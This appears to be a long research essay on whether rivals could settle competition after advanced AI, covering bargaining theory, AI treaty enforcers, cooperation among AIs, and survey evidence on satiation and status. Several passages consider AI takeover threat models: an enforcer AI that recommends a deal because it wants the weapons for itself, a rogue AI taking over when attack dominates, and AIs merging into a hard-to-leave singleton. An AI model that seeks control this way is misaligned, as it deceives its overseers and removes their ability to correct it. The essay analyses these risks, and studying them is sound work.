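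Two countries lead the race to AGI, but the balance between them may not last. RAND has built a dynamic model of AGI competition between two economies to study when feedback from economic growth turns a temporary lead into a lasting limit on the rival's ability to compete. A two-state equilibrium has time to form if leads are temporary, but one side may end up dominant if an early lead becomes durable. Citizens' welfare will then depend on how that side governs without a serious competitor.

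Competition might even end itself. *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003) argues that rivalry between states makes weapons and war ever more destructive, which pushes states to combine, while individuals and groups struggle for recognition. Wendt expects this process to pass through five stages and end in a world state, a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Selection would then lead towards a settlement, contrary to the usual fear that it would erode one. The argument requires states to survive their own weapons long enough to unite. It also requires attack to remain a threat, since AI that made every border easy to defend would remove much of the pressure to join.

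## Bargaining theory and whether rivals could agree to stop competing

Selection reshapes values and institutions only while rivals keep competing, and rivals might agree to stop. They would need terms that both prefer to continued competition, and some assurance that nobody will break them later. Neither side would have to conquer the other, and they would not have to share values.

Rivals can often find terms that suit both, because so much competition is negative-sum. If two states each have an income of 100 and spend 30 on weapons, cutting both budgets to 5 would give neither an advantage and leave each with 25 more to spend on something else. The race to settle space could work the same way. Two civilisations might be heading for the same 1,000 galaxies, each able to travel faster by burning 40% of the resources it reaches. If neither does so, each gets 500 galaxies. If both do, they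 still split the galaxies evenly, but each keeps only 300 galaxies' worth of resources. Neither can safely hold back alone, because if only one burned resources for speed, it might reach 900 galaxies and keep the equivalent of 540. A binding agreement to travel slowly would therefore leave each 200 galaxies better off than if both raced.

### Why rational rivals still fight

War is destructive, so both sides would be better off agreeing to a division that reflected its likely result without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, and gave two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach them. One is private information. States know more than outsiders do about their own strength and resolve, and can gain by misrepresenting both. The other is the commitment problem, which arises when a state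 cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain that it would later gain by breaking.

When power is shifting, the commitment problem can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid. Suppose two states are dividing resources worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. Today they are equally strong, so each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, and both would prefer a permanent equal division. But in ten years one of them will have a 90% chance of winning. War will then be worth 90 − 10 = 80 to it, so it will demand at least 80, whatever it promised before. That leaves at most 20 for the declining state, which does better by fighting now, when it can expect 40.

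*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasons for war to AI and argues that they create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. AI could shift power much faster than ordinary economic growth does, and a state that expected its rival to pull ahead within months would have little time to negotiate.

### An enforcer that both sides build

Within a country, people can rely on contracts because courts and police punish those who break them. Rival powers have never had a global institution that they trusted with enough weapons to do the same. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay named after the trap in which a declining power attacks a rising one while it still can, suggests that AI could enforce agreements between rivals. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* had already suggested that groups with different values might jointly design AI systems that represent a compromise between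 them, then give those systems the military power to enforce it.

The two powers would agree on terms and train an AI system together to apply them. Each would inspect and test the system, and they would hold its weights in joint custody. They would then give it control of enough force to defeat either power if it cheated. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) explains that nobody has built a human version because an international army strong enough to enforce the treaty would be the most valuable thing in the world to capture or influence. An AI enforcer might be safer, because the parties could in principle design its motives to be tamper-proof and easy to verify.

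That condition is hard to meet. Inspecting a model's weights is not enough to predict how it will behave, one side might secretly sabotage the joint training, and the tools for checking the model need checking too. The parties could use the tests that Finnveden and colleagues propose for a single institution and add simulated crises in which the terms favour their rival.

The enforcer would also have to monitor both sides' computing power, weapons and AI research, much of which they would want to keep secret from each other. An AI system has an advantage over human inspectors here, because it could examine each side's secrets and report only whether that side was complying, and the parties could then erase its memory of everything else.

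*Freeing Thucydides* argues that verification only has to be good enough to make the deal better than the alternative. In the example of the declining state, the stronger state gets 50 by keeping its promise and 80 by breaking it. Suppose the enforcer catches a breach with probability *q* and takes away everything the cheat has. Breaking the promise is then worth 80(1 − *q*), which is less than 50 whenever *q* is above 37.5%. But this assumes the enforcer acts in time. It could not punish a state that built an overwhelming weapon before anyone noticed. Forethought worries that the technologies needed for such a breakout could be easy to assemble in secret.

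A deal can hold without a common enforcer. The two powers could grow in step, each retaliating against small violations by the other. This works only if each can observe the other's strength, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty followed this logic by limiting defences against nuclear weapons, so that each superpower remained vulnerable to the other. Alternatively, each side could put its forces under an AI system programmed to retaliate even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. Each would then have to check that the other's system worked as described.

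The power to make binding commitments can also cause conflict. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before discovering that their demands are incompatible. The agenda studies changes to the way agents bargain that would leave all of them better off. For instance, the AIs might agree beforehand to draw lots if their demands clash. But a milder penalty for clashing might tempt both to demand more.

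Political leaders would also have to trust the enforcer. *Freeing Thucydides* expects this to become easier as AI systems take over more military and economic work, because leaders will already rely on the systems that negotiate the deal and explain its benefits. That could persuade leaders, but it wouldn't show that the deal was sound, because an AI that wanted control of the weapons for its own ends would also recommend it. A reader of the essay objected that rising stakes might make uncertainty intolerable and lead to war before any agreement. The essay accepts that faster change makes commitment harder, but argues that it also increases the pressure to negotiate. It is uncertain whether AI would speed up treaty-making more than it sped up the race, and the answer might differ between pairs of rivals.

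### Making a deal before the winner is known

Rivals have most to gain from a deal while neither knows who will win. In Forethought's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an even chance of winning the race to advanced AI. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, so its utility is the logarithm of what it holds. The guaranteed amount that would be as good as the gamble is then

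√(10,000 × 1) = 100 units

An equal division would give each side 5,000, or 50 times as much. Both should prefer it by a wide margin.

Both sides would accept an equal split only while each has between roughly an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. At a 95% chance, the gamble is worth 10,000^0.95, or about 6,300 units, to the leader, which would therefore reject 5,000. An unequal deal would still benefit both sides, since the weaker one would accept very little, but the total gain from agreeing shrinks as the result becomes more certain.

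This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants people to understand their own values better before settling anything. One compromise is to make early agreements temporary. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would prove. But a treaty with an expiry date gives each party a reason to build up its strength before the next negotiation. *Freeing Thucydides* therefore predicts that small agreements will grow into comprehensive and permanent ones. Such agreements might remove weapons from politics but leave culture and belief free to change, which would fall short of a full end-state.

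### Dividing a billion units

Satiation can make agreement much easier. Suppose two parties are competing for a billion units of resources. The first has utility x/(x + 1,000) when it holds *x* units, so it gets half its maximum utility from 1,000 units and gains very little beyond a few million. The second party's utility is its share of the total. If they fight with even odds and the winner takes everything, each expects about half of its maximum utility.

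Instead, they could agree to give the first party a million units and the second the remaining 999 million:

First party: 1,000,000 / 1,001,000 ≈ 99.9%

Second party: 999,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 99.9%

Both parties get almost everything they could want, even though one share is 999 times the other. The division is also close to the Nash bargaining solution, a standard theory that recommends the agreement with the largest product of the two parties' gains over fighting. Here, that agreement gives the first party about 999,000 units.

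The two parties could still fail to agree. The first would accept anything above about 1,000 units, and the second would give up as much as 500 million to avoid a fight, so the range of possible deals is enormous and each party prefers a different end of it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev might not have been sure of resolving the Cuban Missile Crisis, because some problems of this kind do not depend on bargaining skill. Satiation reduces the danger, because holding out for 500 million units instead of one million would raise the first party's satisfaction only from 99.9% to 99.9998%, which is hardly worth risking a war for.

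If neither party is satiable, they gain much less from a deal. When both value resources in proportion to their share, an equal division gives each 50%, which is what each would expect from a fight that destroyed nothing. A deal then benefits them only by avoiding destruction. If a fight would destroy a tenth of the total, each expects 45% from fighting, and both would accept any division between 45:55 and 55:45.

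Now suppose that each party wants only to hold more than the other. A division of 501 million to 499 million satisfies one completely and the other not at all, while an equal division satisfies neither. Abundance does not help, because the same is true if the total is a thousand times larger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* cites Fearon's suggestion that parties draw lots for a prize they cannot split. A lottery would give each of these rivals the same even chance of winning as a fight, but the loser would want to fight as soon as the result was known, so someone would have to enforce it.

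*Freeing Thucydides* also recommends lotteries for parties with incompatible goals, except when they value each other's losses, because destruction then no longer harms both. The essay treats this exception as contrived, but people who care only about rank come close to it, because destroying a rival's property puts them ahead just as adding to their own does.

Few people care only about rank, and people with mixed motives can still reach a deal. If the first party also wanted to hold more than the second, it would still accept the million units as long as rank made up less than about half of what it cared about. How much people care about rank has to be estimated from surveys and economic data.

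### Trade between moral views

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, extends this reasoning to groups with different moral beliefs. The essay is mainly about whether the future could be nearly as good as possible, not whether it would be stable. But the two questions overlap, because a group that already has almost everything it values has less reason to reopen a settlement.

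In one of the essay's examples, most people want a comfortable, familiar world, while a minority of total utilitarians, perhaps a much smaller group, want as much wellbeing as possible, summed over everyone who ever lives. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, which would give each group a future close to the best it could imagine. Other differences in preferences also help groups reach a deal. Some may want planets suitable for life, or care especially about our solar system, while others don't mind where their resources are. Some may also want resources soon, while others are willing to wait.

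Groups with different values can sometimes use the same resources to satisfy both. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, which could suit both groups better than dividing the resources. Groups whose values look similar may have less to offer each other. Two people who want everyone to worship different gods cannot combine their aims, but either might strike a good bargain with someone who cares mostly about the environment.

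MacAskill and Moorhouse are less hopeful about compromise between views whose demands grow in proportion to resources. If two such views each require a very specific use of matter and energy, a compromise is unlikely to give either much more than it would get from its own share. Wealth could make such conflicts more common. Once people have satisfied their easier wants, they may turn to goals that still benefit from more resources, whether that is helping others or building more shrines to themselves. The first party in the billion-unit example would be much harder to please if it developed such a goal after signing the deal.

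The timing of the bargain therefore matters here too. People who are still fairly poor may settle for enough to live well, but if they bargain after becoming rich, the wants they have left may be insatiable.

### Threats and blocked trades

Bargaining also allows extortion. In the essay's example, Bob cares about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not, so Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob hands over resources. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he may think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. If some harms take far fewer resources to cause than equally large benefits, using even a small fraction of the world's resources to carry out threats could cancel most of the good that trade achieves. People with strong scruples may be especially vulnerable, because they are less willing to make threats of their own.

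An enforcer could ban threats, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented extortion. Anyone who expected to profit from extortion would want compensation for giving it up, and compensating them would itself reward the threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse have not studied the problem in depth, and note that researchers publish little about it, partly because discussing threats can make them more likely.

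Other obstacles could prevent beneficial trades altogether. If only a few people hold power, many moral views will have nobody to bargain for them. A majority might ban things that it doesn't value but a minority values highly, even though the minority would gladly have offered something in return for permission. Voters may support a policy to show loyalty to their group rather than because they want its results. An early lock-in could rule out the best arrangements before anyone proposes them, and competition might determine the future without anybody choosing it.

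Some of these obstacles would make a settlement worse without making it less stable. With AI systems loyal only to them, the leaders of the major powers could agree to divide the world among themselves, take everyone else's property and enforce the result indefinitely. *Freeing Thucydides* acknowledges this possibility, since any settlement favours whoever holds power at the time.

### Cooperation that grows out of competition

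Rivals may not need a single treaty to cooperate. In a talk at the San Diego post-AGI workshop in December 2025, Beren Millidge argued that competition among many AIs could itself produce cooperation. He was responding to Alexander's fear that competition destroys everything except the drive to win. Millidge points out that human kindness, friendship and love evolved under fierce competition, because a group whose members help one another can defeat individuals who fight alone. He thinks anger and envy are useful too because they move people to punish cheats and resist anyone who becomes too powerful. He also thinks moral rules and political ideas such as liberalism help large groups cooperate, and that a society of AIs might arrive at something similar.

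He supports this with an example from biology. Plankton compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single type has displaced the rest. When one type becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which limits its success. This is good evidence that competition can preserve variety, but weaker evidence about kindness, because the same process also produces parasites and predators.

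Millidge lists conditions under which he would expect cooperative values to develop. The agents need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them, and they need opportunities for mutual gain. They must deal with each other repeatedly, remember what happened and have reputations to lose. They must also communicate well and be able to detect and punish defection (taking advantage of a partner who cooperates). Finally, their computing power must be limited, because agents that cannot work out the best action in every case will rely on general rules such as "do not steal". Millidge regards human values as rules of this kind.

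A repeated prisoner's dilemma illustrates how several of these conditions fit together. In each round, two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5. Let *d* be the probability that there will be another round and *m* the probability that a defection comes to light, after which cooperation ends for good. A single defection gains 2 at once. It does not pay as long as

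d(1 + m) ≥ 1

*d* must be at least 0.5 if every defection is detected, and at least 0.8 if a quarter are. If none are, cooperation is worthwhile only in a game that is certain never to end. Long relationships can therefore partly make up for poor monitoring. But even when these conditions hold, permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so cooperation is possible but not guaranteed.

AIs might meet some of the conditions better than people do. They could share thoughts directly, remember a betrayal for centuries and read one another's source code. Millidge also gives several reasons why the conditions might fail:

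- One AI might become too strong for the others to restrain. Being stronger than any single rival is not enough for this, since an AI with 30% of all power still has to fear a coalition of the remaining 70%.
- AIs might have single, directly opposed goals. One that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staplers have fewer opportunities to trade than people, who want many things at different times.
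- AIs with enough computing power might calculate exactly when to defect, and so have no need for values in the human sense.
- AIs might merge instead of trading, so that there were no longer separate agents to cooperate.

Perfect monitoring would make cheating impossible, but the values people developed to prevent it might then disappear because they would no longer have a purpose.

Merging matters most for the idea of an end-state. Millidge argues that empires stop growing largely because rulers cannot trust their generals and officials. An AI could send out copies of itself and stay in close contact with them, which might let far larger organisations hold together. If joining the largest one was usually worthwhile, merging could end in a singleton, which Millidge thinks would be very hard to leave. Its values would probably be a compromise, because minds would refuse to join a group whose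 aims they disliked. He also considers less permanent outcomes, in which some members might reproduce at the expense of the whole, as cancer cells do, or minds might merge for a while and then separate, as slime moulds do.

Humans might be left out of these arrangements entirely. If AIs became much more powerful than people, the condition of roughly equal power would hold among the AIs but not between AIs and humans. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely between AIs and humans, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, people cannot easily interpret AI systems, and the two analyse information differently. Millidge tentatively suggests aligning as many AIs as possible, so that the aligned ones would band together against the rest, and connecting human brains more directly to AI systems.

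Cooperation that exists because it helps a group compete does not end competition either. Two highly cooperative alliances can still fight each other, and once one wins, its members may have less reason to keep cooperating. Millidge's mechanism could produce the parties to a settlement and the habits that help them reach one, but the alliances would still need something to keep the peace between them.

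### Defence-dominance and those who refuse

How much enforcement a settlement needs depends on how far the world is defence-dominant. Suppose an attacker needs *k* times as much force as a defender. A party with a share *s* of the world's military force can then hold out against everyone else combined if

s > 1/(1 + k)

When *k* is 1, a power needs more than half of all force. When *k* is 10, it needs about 9%, and when *k* is 100, about 1%. At these higher values, several powers could coexist without trusting one another or building a common enforcer.

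The same advantage protects anyone who rejects the settlement. If *k* is 10, a hold-out with 10% of the world's force can resist a coalition that controls the other 90%. Millidge argued in a January 2026 post that a rogue AI could be contained and eventually shut down if enough other AIs were aligned and defence was at least roughly as strong as attack. If attack had a large advantage, a single rogue might take over. But strong defences that help others contain a rogue may also prevent them from shutting it down once it has fortified its own territory.

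A party that values only growth, like Carlsmith's locusts, might accept a deal that gave it more than it expected to win by fighting, but not one that required it to slow down. While unclaimed territory remained, the others would have to stop it before it left, match its speed and waste resources themselves, or let it go and accept a smaller share. They would probably lose least by stopping it early, though *AGI and Lock-in* points out that the need to stop it would largely disappear once a dominant institution's own colonists had claimed everything within reach.

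Other hold-outs may respond to pressure. Eva B proposes that countries in a coalition against building superintelligence restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with those outside it, escalating to sanctions, embargoes and finally full economic isolation if necessary. This could work on a country that depends on trade, but it would have little effect on a power whose AI systems already produced everything it needed.

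Newcomers that never had the chance to sign pose a different problem. New people and new AI systems will keep appearing, and including those with modest wants takes few resources at first. In the billion-unit example, each additional party that receives a million units reduces the second party's share by only 0.1% of the total. But 999 additional parties would leave it with nothing, and an AI that could copy itself might create that many within hours. A settlement that promised every newcomer a share would therefore also need rules about who could create newcomers, and an enforcer able to stop anyone who broke those rules.

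## Survey and economic evidence on satiation and status

A party whose wants can be fully met is easy to satisfy in a bargain, but one that wants to stand above everyone else may reject a share of any size. Whether most people are more like the first or the second is partly an empirical question. Economists and psychologists have studied what people do with extra money and free time, how satisfied they are at different incomes, and whether they would accept less if it meant having more than their neighbours.

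### Keynes's two kinds of need

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours' situation, and relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying them lifts them above their fellows. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, because the standard to beat rises with the general level of wealth. He expected people to satisfy their absolute needs much sooner than most of his readers supposed, and then to devote their energy to non-economic purposes.

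Keynes predicted in 1930 that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher by 2030, which requires growth of only about 1.4% to 2.1% a year. He thought people would still want some work out of habit, but that a fifteen-hour week would be enough for most of them. He was less confident that they would enjoy their freedom, because he saw the idle rich of his day as an "advance guard" for everyone else and thought most of them had failed disastrously to use their time well.

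Keynes also expected some people to keep pursuing wealth blindly, but he thought others would stop feeling obliged to applaud them. Rich people who want to be superior need others to admire their wealth, so Keynes's forecast was partly about what people would admire.

### Why people still work

Keynes's prediction about income was right. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, calculates that British output per person in 2011 was a little over five times its 1931 level. But men's average working week had fallen only from about 48 hours to 35.

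Over a whole life the change is much larger. A 20-year-old man could expect about 169,000 waking hours outside paid work in 1931 and 268,000 in 2011, an increase of 58%, which Crafts thinks is more than Keynes would have predicted. Almost 70% of the increase comes in retirement, and people work long hours beforehand partly to pay for it. The length of the working week is therefore poor evidence that people prefer goods to free time.

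Wages complicate the evidence further. A higher wage lets people afford more time off, but it also means they give up more money for each hour they don't work. This may help explain why highly educated British men, who had the most leisure in the early twentieth century, worked slightly longer by 2014 than men with little education. If AGI made human labour almost worthless, people would give up little pay by taking time off, and they might choose very differently.

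Beretta, Bariviera and colleagues (2024) argue in *Productivity and Keynes's 15-Hour Work Week Prediction for 2030* that low productivity, rather than new wants, has kept Americans from working the fifteen-hour week Keynes predicted. American workers averaged 2,316 hours a year in 1929 and 1,765 in 2019, whereas a fifteen-hour week would mean 780. To produce six times as much as a worker did in 1929 in only 780 hours, an American would have to produce about $179 an hour, but the projection for 2030 is about $79.

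But this explanation assumes that people need six times as much. At $79 an hour, working fifteen hours a week, or 780 hours a year, would produce about $62,000, which is 2.7 times what the average worker produced in all of 1929. Americans could work that little on average and still be much richer than Keynes's contemporaries. Productivity explains the long hours only if people's idea of "enough" has risen, or if employers and housing costs prevent them from choosing shorter hours.

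Institutions clearly have some effect on working hours. Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, notes that Americans work considerably more than Western Europeans at similar productivity, and connects this with differences in welfare provision, economic policy and the influence of finance. He also doubts that Keynes meant a fifteen-hour week to be the norm by 2030, since Keynes wrote that people would need some work "for many ages to come".

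Standards for housework rose as the means of meeting them improved. The economist Betsey Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, describes how washing machines and vacuum cleaners at first led women to aim for cleaner houses and more elaborate meals. American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework in 1965. Mothers and fathers together now spend less than that, so the escalation did eventually end. Many women then took paid jobs and turned their ambitions elsewhere.

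### Hirsch on positional goods

Fred Hirsch's *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) develops Keynes's idea of relative needs. Hirsch separated the material economy, whose output can keep growing, from the positional economy, which includes things that are scarce by nature, such as unspoilt coastline, things that are scarce because of how society is organised, such as senior jobs, and things that crowding ruins. Growth makes material goods cheaper and leaves people with more money to compete for positional ones. Education is one of his main examples. If employers give the best jobs to the best-qualified applicants, more schooling for everyone raises the entry requirements for those jobs without creating more of them.

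A hypothetical town has 1,000 households and 100 houses with a sea view. Each household has an income of 50 a year and spends 40 on necessities, so it can offer at most 10 in extra rent for a view. Incomes then rise tenfold while necessities still cost 40. Each household can now offer 460, or 46 times as much, and 900 households still have no view.

AI might relieve some of this scarcity. Faster transport would bring more beaches within reach. A good enough simulation might satisfy someone who just likes looking at the sea, but it would not satisfy someone who wants the view because the neighbours lack it. Hirsch shows where competition is likely to move as people become richer. Whether the losers would mind enough to overturn a settlement is a separate question.

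### Whether growth makes countries happier

If relative needs dominated, a country could grow richer without its people becoming more satisfied. The economist Richard Easterlin reported this pattern in 1974. *The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O'Connor, 2025) defines the paradox as the finding that richer people and richer countries are happier at any one time, but happiness does not trend upwards as incomes grow. Social comparison could explain both parts. Richer people may be happier because they compare themselves with poorer ones, but when everyone's income rises, so does the standard of comparison.

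*The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) defends the claim against its critics. Nigeria's output per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, yet average life satisfaction fell. Across data sets covering up to 123 countries, even the largest estimate implies that an extra percentage point of annual growth would take about a century to raise average happiness by one point.

That estimate is larger than it sounds. An extra percentage point of growth each year for a century makes a country 2.7 times richer than it would have been otherwise. *Easterlin paradox* (2026), an analysis of 156 countries between 2010 and 2024, finds that a country 2.7 times richer than another typically scores about 0.8 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The surveys ask slightly different questions, so the comparison is rough, but O'Connor's largest estimate for growth over time is about as big as the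 undisputed gap between rich and poor countries. The main disagreement is over whether the long-run effect can be distinguished from zero.

Stevenson, who has studied income and satisfaction with the economist Justin Wolfers, thinks satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount. She finds a similar relationship within countries, between them and over time, and sees no clear point of satiation, though she doesn't rule one out. *Easterlin paradox* also finds that satisfaction rises with a country's own income, by about 0.9 points per doubling, although the two moved in opposite directions in 41% of the countries with enough data. It suggests that recessions and recoveries may explain why the rise is so steep. O'Connor's main complaint about such studies is that they confuse short-run swings with long-run trends.

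The long-run results depend heavily on method. Founders Pledge's *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?* repeats Easterlin's analysis and reports that the paradox largely disappears if one more country counts as a former communist economy in transition, or if the data end in 2020 instead of 2019. This sensitivity makes the finding weak evidence for either side. For high-income countries, the closest existing thing to a society of abundance, the Economics Observatory reports no significant correlation between income growth and happiness growth from 2009 to 2019.

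Neither side has found that wants run out. If Stevenson is right, abundance should ease rivalry, because people keep gaining from higher incomes and can all gain at once, but it won't if social comparison keeps happiness flat. O'Connor also mentions explanations unrelated to rank, such as pollution and weakening social ties. If those are the cause, a society could grow rich while avoiding them.

### The search for a satiation point

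Later evidence from individuals casts doubt on the idea that happiness stops rising above a certain income. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton used more than 450,000 answers to yes-or-no questions about the previous day and concluded that happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth then used smartphones to ask 33,391 employed American adults how they felt at that moment, usually three times a day for several weeks. In his data, happiness kept rising well beyond $200,000.

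Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, reanalysed the smartphone data together to resolve the conflict. Among the least happy 15% at each income, happiness rose with income up to $100,000 and barely rose after that. They suggest that money does not relieve the miseries that remain at that point, such as bereavement and depression. Among the happiest 30%, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it. The older questions did not detect this because most happy people already gave the most positive answer available.

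Two replies weaken the case for a threshold. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the $100,000 figure came from the earlier study, not the new data. When he let the data determine the shape of the curve, he found no strong evidence of flattening below $200,000 and had few observations above that. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, object that the analysis compares different people at different incomes without adjusting for anything else about them, so it cannot show what more money would do for any particular unhappy person.

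*Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) extends the comparison to two samples of wealthy people, one of 49 and the other of 2,129. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, people on low incomes rated their life satisfaction just above 4 out of 7 on average, and the wealthy rated theirs close to 6. *The Happiness of Millionaires* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues) covers more than 4,000 millionaires and reports that greater wealth was associated with greater happiness only above about $8 million to $10 million, and then only modestly.

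Income has a small effect on mood. In the smartphone data, typical happiness was about five points higher on a 100-point scale at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000. Kahneman and Deaton had found that a fourfold difference in income affected mood less than a third as much as a headache did.

Even wants that never run out may give people little reason to fight. Suppose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, and someone can gamble on a coup that will double their wealth if it succeeds and leave them with a hundredth of it if it fails. The gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above

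ln 100 / (ln 100 + ln 2) ≈ 87%

This holds at any level of wealth. People with such preferences would be unlikely to join a rebellion over money if they had something to lose and cared about nothing else but money.

### How much people care about their position

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tested how much people value relative position in *Is More Always Better?* (1998). They asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, the respondent earned $50,000 a year and other people earned $25,000. In the other, the respondent earned $100,000 and other people earned $200,000. About half chose the first, giving up half their purchasing power to earn more than others.

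A simple model, which is not Solnick and Hemenway's own, shows what that choice implies. Let a person's satisfaction be

ln(own income) − w × ln(others' income)

where *w* is the weight they give to other people's income. Someone prefers the first world if *w* is greater than ln 2 / ln 8, which is one third. If about half of the respondents chose it, the typical weight was close to a third. When everyone's income doubles, a person with that weight gains two thirds as much as they would from doubling their own income alone. For growth to bring no gain at all, as in the strongest version of Easterlin's paradox, *w* would have to be 1. The survey therefore shows a considerable concern for position, but one that still leaves room for everyone to benefit from abundance.

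Respondents' concern for position was strongest for attractiveness and a supervisor's praise, and weakest for holiday time. People who took the benefits of AI as leisure might therefore compete less than people who took them as income. But AI-driven growth would not obviously make praise or attractiveness more plentiful.

These were hypothetical choices by a small group at one university. Some respondents may also have ignored the assurance about prices and worried that neighbours with $200,000 would outbid them for houses. That would be a practical reason to dislike being relatively poor rather than a wish to be superior.

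*Income and Well-Being*, a study of Chinese households, compares people's own incomes with the average for their county. Higher personal income was associated with greater happiness and life satisfaction and with less negative emotion, whereas higher average county income was associated only with less negative emotion. The study's interpretation, which Keynes might have shared, is that money relieves hunger and cold regardless of what the neighbours have, but makes people happy mainly through comparison with others.

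### Lottery winners and heirs

Most studies of income cannot separate the effect of money from the effects of the traits that help people earn it. Lottery studies come closer, because chance decides who wins among people who buy similar tickets. A famous 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues found that Illinois lottery winners were not significantly happier than other people from the same areas, but it included only 22 winners, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

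Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, in *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the difference did not fade. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller. These results do not fit the idea that people adapt completely to any level of wealth.

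Lottery winners mostly keep working. A Swedish study by Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that winners reduced their yearly earnings by about 1% of the prize, so someone who won $100,000 would earn roughly $1,000 less a year. One reason may be that some prizes were too small to live on, but people may also value the company and status that a job provides, and after AGI they might not be able to keep their jobs.

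How people get their money seems to matter too. Donnelly and colleagues found that millionaires who had earned their wealth were moderately happier than equally wealthy people who had inherited it. Citizens living on a payment from an automated economy would be more like the heirs. The comparison does not prove that earning wealth made people happier, since those who build fortunes may have been happier to begin with.

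### From a working society to an abundant one

A lottery winner becomes richer than before and also richer than the neighbours. If everyone won, the second change would not happen. Almost all the data on rich people combine absolute and relative wealth in the same way, because rich people live among poorer ones and can pay them to cook, clean and drive. Nobody has observed a large society in which everyone is wealthy and nobody needs a job, so researchers can't yet separate the effects of wealth from those of rank at that level.

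Killingsworth's smartphone study included only employed adults, who already had a role and colleagues. Retired people are a better guide to life without work. Stevenson cites research showing that lower-income workers felt a greater sense of purpose after they retired. But retired people can look back on a career and live in a society that regards their retirement as earned, advantages that a 25-year-old whom no employer had ever needed would lack.

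Extrapolation is also risky because satisfaction surveys have a maximum score. In *Easterlin paradox*, the line relating income to satisfaction reaches about 7.1 out of 10 at $60,000 per person. Extended at the same slope, it would reach 10 at about $2.5 million. Above that income, the survey could not record further gains, so researchers could not tell whether people were fully satisfied or had only reached the top of the scale. Future inventions might also create new wants, as the smartphone did, or let people buy things that nobody can buy today, such as an extra century of healthy life.

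Averages also hide the people most likely to cause trouble. If one person in 10,000 had an insatiable wish to rule, a survey would need about 30,000 randomly chosen people to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Killingsworth's sample was large enough, but he asked people how they felt, not whether they wanted power. A survey that did ask would depend on ambitious people answering honestly.

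### Comfort from an AI

Experiments on AI-written sympathy test whether machines could supply some of the recognition that money cannot buy. Yin, Jia and Wakslak, in *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (2024), had people describe a difficult situation and gave them a reply from a human or a chatbot, sometimes with a false label of its source. According to the summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people generally found the AI's replies more supportive but felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. When the labels were accurate, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by the human and the AI.

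Later work has confirmed the effect of the label. In one experiment described in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, an AI wrote every reply, but people rated the replies as more empathetic when the label named a human author. The paper also reports that when people could choose where to seek empathy, they chose humans even though they rated the AI's empathy more highly, so many people evidently want something besides a well-written reply.

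The penalty for the AI label is modest. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people read medical advice labeled as written by a human, an AI or both. Readers rated advice with the human label 0.27 standard deviations more empathetic than advice with the AI label. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of "human" advice would give a higher rating than a random reader of "AI" advice about 58% of the time. The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

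Advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI did no better than advice labelled as the AI's alone. In the experiment on empathy, people rated supposedly human replies lower the more they suspected that an AI had edited them. If most people wrote with AI help, kind words from friends could lose some of their value too. AI would then make recognition between people scarcer, at least in writing.

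The findings give some support to the philosophical claim that recognition depends on who gives it, but they also show that an AI can comfort people who know they are talking to an AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* mentions a study in which people benefited from a 25-minute conversation about their feelings whether they believed their partner was a human or a machine. The paper suggests that attitudes may improve as people become used to AI.

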